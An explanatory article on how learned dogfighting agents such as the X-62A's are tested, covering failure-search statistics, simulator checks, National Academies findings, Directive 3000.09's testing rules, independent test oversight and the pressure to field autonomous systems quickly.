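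Because the search deliberately targets dangerous conditions, testers can't treat the share of runs that fail as the agent's failure rate. They have to adjust for how rarely those conditions occur. Suppose they expect one fight in 1,000 to involve a very fast pass, and the agent fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated fast passes. Fast passes then add 0.05 × 0.001 to the overall failure rate, or one failure in 20,000 fights. Random testing would have needed about a million fights to find the same 50 failures. However, the estimate depends on fast passes being that rare, and an enemy could make them common.

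Errors in the simulator also affect the search, so developers may learn more from a flight that checks the simulator than from one that only adds another success. Before each flight, engineers can have the simulator predict a range that should contain the result 90% of the time, such as a range for the closest distance between the two jets. Over 20 flights, about 18 results should fall inside their ranges. If only 12 do, the simulator's ranges almost certainly miss more than 10% of the time, because accurate ranges would give a result that bad in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 20 flights. Twenty flights are therefore enough to detect a simulator this poor, though far too few to show that an agent rarely fails. Even if the simulator passes, its predictions are reliable only for the kinds of flight the engineers compared.

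Designed experiments save flights by changing several factors at once. Suppose testers want to know how five factors, each with two settings, affect an agent: its altitude, its speed, the opponent's starting position, jamming and the amount of fuel. If they change one factor at a time and want eight flights for each setting they compare, they need eight flights at the standard settings and eight more for each of the five changes, or 48 in total.

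A balanced plan needs only 16 flights. Each factor is at its high setting in eight flights and at its low setting in the other eight, and for any two factors, each combination of settings occurs equally often. Testers can use all 16 flights to estimate the effect of each factor, but some results will be ambiguous. If the agent does badly only when it is low, slow and jammed, part of that effect will look exactly like an effect of the other two factors acting together, and the testers would need more flights to tell them apart.

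Comparing two versions of an agent takes many more trials. Testers need roughly 430 fights with each version to reliably distinguish an agent that wins 90% of its fights from one that wins 95%. That many fights are easy to run in simulation, but no published X-62A campaign has come close to that number in the air.

Government testers may also lack access to an agent's training data or weights. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), whose team included a member of the Pentagon's operational-test office, consider many of the newer methods for testing machine learning inadequate for defence programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. The failure search described above requires neither the training data nor the weights, as long as the developer lets the tester run the agent in a simulator thousands of times.

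### What the National Academies found

The National Academies published their study in September 2023, the month of the X-62A dogfights. The committee found that the Air Force had tested its AI systems largely through "ad hoc and bespoke processes", with no service-wide testing policy or infrastructure. Most of the projects it reviewed had followed sound commercial practice, so its main complaint was that methods did not carry over from one project to the next. It still concluded that the Air Force could not successfully incorporate AI at that time. Federal News Network reported that the committee considered the difficulty common to federal agencies.

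A more basic question was what requirement to test an AI system against. An engineer can require a wing to survive 9 g and then test it under that load. An equivalent requirement for a dogfighting agent is much harder to write. Whether an agent meets a target such as Shield AI's 90% kill rate depends on the opponent, and its score may change each time engineers retrain it.

*U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) reports that the committee's recommendations included immediate and sustained investment in staff, digital infrastructure and testing. The committee also wanted the Air Force to put instruments on AI systems in service, so that engineers could see how their performance changed, and to develop standard ways of measuring how well people work with these systems.

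The committee's main organisational recommendation was to appoint a senior official, a general or a civilian of similar rank, with authority over AI testing across the whole service. In 2022 the Air Force had given the title of chief of AI test and operations to an officer who already commanded an operations group. Tucker Hamilton held that title when he told his rogue-drone story. The committee welcomed the appointment but judged that the post had too little authority to make the necessary changes.

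Later projects, such as Eglin's watchdog flights and VENOM, partly address the committee's complaint about infrastructure. It is much less clear that they address its complaint about authority and common standards, because each programme still seems to set its own measures of success. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, makes a broader criticism in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, saying that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other advanced software that needs continuous updates.

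### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules for testing autonomous weapons are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

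The directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed aircraft, so it probably does not apply to an X-62A that fires only simulated weapons. For armed aircraft, the classification depends largely on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A learned agent could fly an entire dogfight and still be part of a semi-autonomous system if a person had selected the opponent. The uncrewed YFQ-44A that fired a missile on an operator's order in July 2026 seems to fit this description.

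The distinction determines how much review a system gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. Semi-autonomous ones don't, but both kinds have to go through the same testing:

- Testers must check the hardware and software, and evaluate the whole system under realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
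- For systems with AI, they must show that the AI is robust enough to meet its design requirements, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data.
- After the initial operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened a critical safety feature.
- The service that owns the system must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

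Under the directive, a change to the system's operating states or the paths between them may require new operational tests of the whole system. For example, an uncrewed jet might have states for transit, attack and returning home after losing its link, and an update might allow it to go straight from a lost link to an attack. Retraining an agent usually leaves the states and paths unchanged, even if the agent now flies quite differently within each state. The general rule on changes still applies, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what testing is appropriate.

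The directive also sets no numerical standard. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as intended and rarely fail. Failures need only be reduced to acceptable levels, on the reasoning that a weapon that never fired would be the safest. One official might accept 14 trials without a failure, while another might want 14,000. The department's research chief is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and any such thresholds would matter more to an agent's testers than most of the directive's text.

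The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, so those should still apply. However, with a waiver, the senior reviewers no longer confirm before fielding that the testing was good enough.

Another check is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes it assesses. Under the directive, this office approves operational test plans for major programmes, judges whether autonomous weapons under its oversight have met the standards, and decides what data to collect once they are in service. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Those 46 people oversee tests of major weapons across all the services, so they have little time for the unfamiliar statistics of learned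 agents.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. Publishing how many systems applied and how many the reviewers sent back would reveal little about any agent's weaknesses.

### The case for moving quickly

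Officials argue that delay also leads to deaths. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a flight test squadron at Edwards in 2024, told Prince that the Air Force could skip testing and shift all the risk to the people who fight, or test forever and never deliver anything. Hegseth made the case more forcefully when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," and cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

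The new command has a tight schedule. It should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The team setting it up will also try a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

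Another memo from September 2026, on defences against drones, shows what faster approval might look like, although it does not apply to agents that fly aircraft. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and a service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. Reusing results makes sense for a radar that stays the same for years, but if engineers retrain an agent every night, someone has to decide after each retraining whether the change was material.

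Statistics give some support to early fielding. A fleet of 100 jets, each flying 200 hours a year, would log 20,000 hours in a year. If nothing went wrong, that would be enough to rule out failure rates above about one in 6,700 hours, while ten test aircraft flying 3,000 hours in total could rule out only rates above one in 1,000. Putting instruments on systems in service, as the National Academies advise, would help engineers collect this evidence. But most of those hours would be peacetime training, engineers would keep updating the agents, and the crews who flew beside them would face the risk in the meantime.

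Senator Ruben Gallego raised this last concern in a letter to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked what the department would do to reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The memorandum still requires AI to be robust and controllable and holds commanders personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A commander who is accountable for an agent therefore has a strong reason to find out how many times testers flew the current version and against which opponents.

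The officials' argument is most convincing for cheap drones that operate far from friendly forces, where losing a few is tolerable and every month of delay does harm. It is much weaker for an armed jet that flies in formation with a crewed one, because a rare failure could kill someone on the same side, and short test campaigns are worst at detecting rare failures.

Speed could also affect who judges the results. National Law Review predicts that a single joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. A unit with a deployment deadline would then help decide whether its own equipment was ready. Under the directive, the independent test office must approve the test plans for major programmes, but it sees a smaller programme's plans only if that programme has been placed under its oversight.
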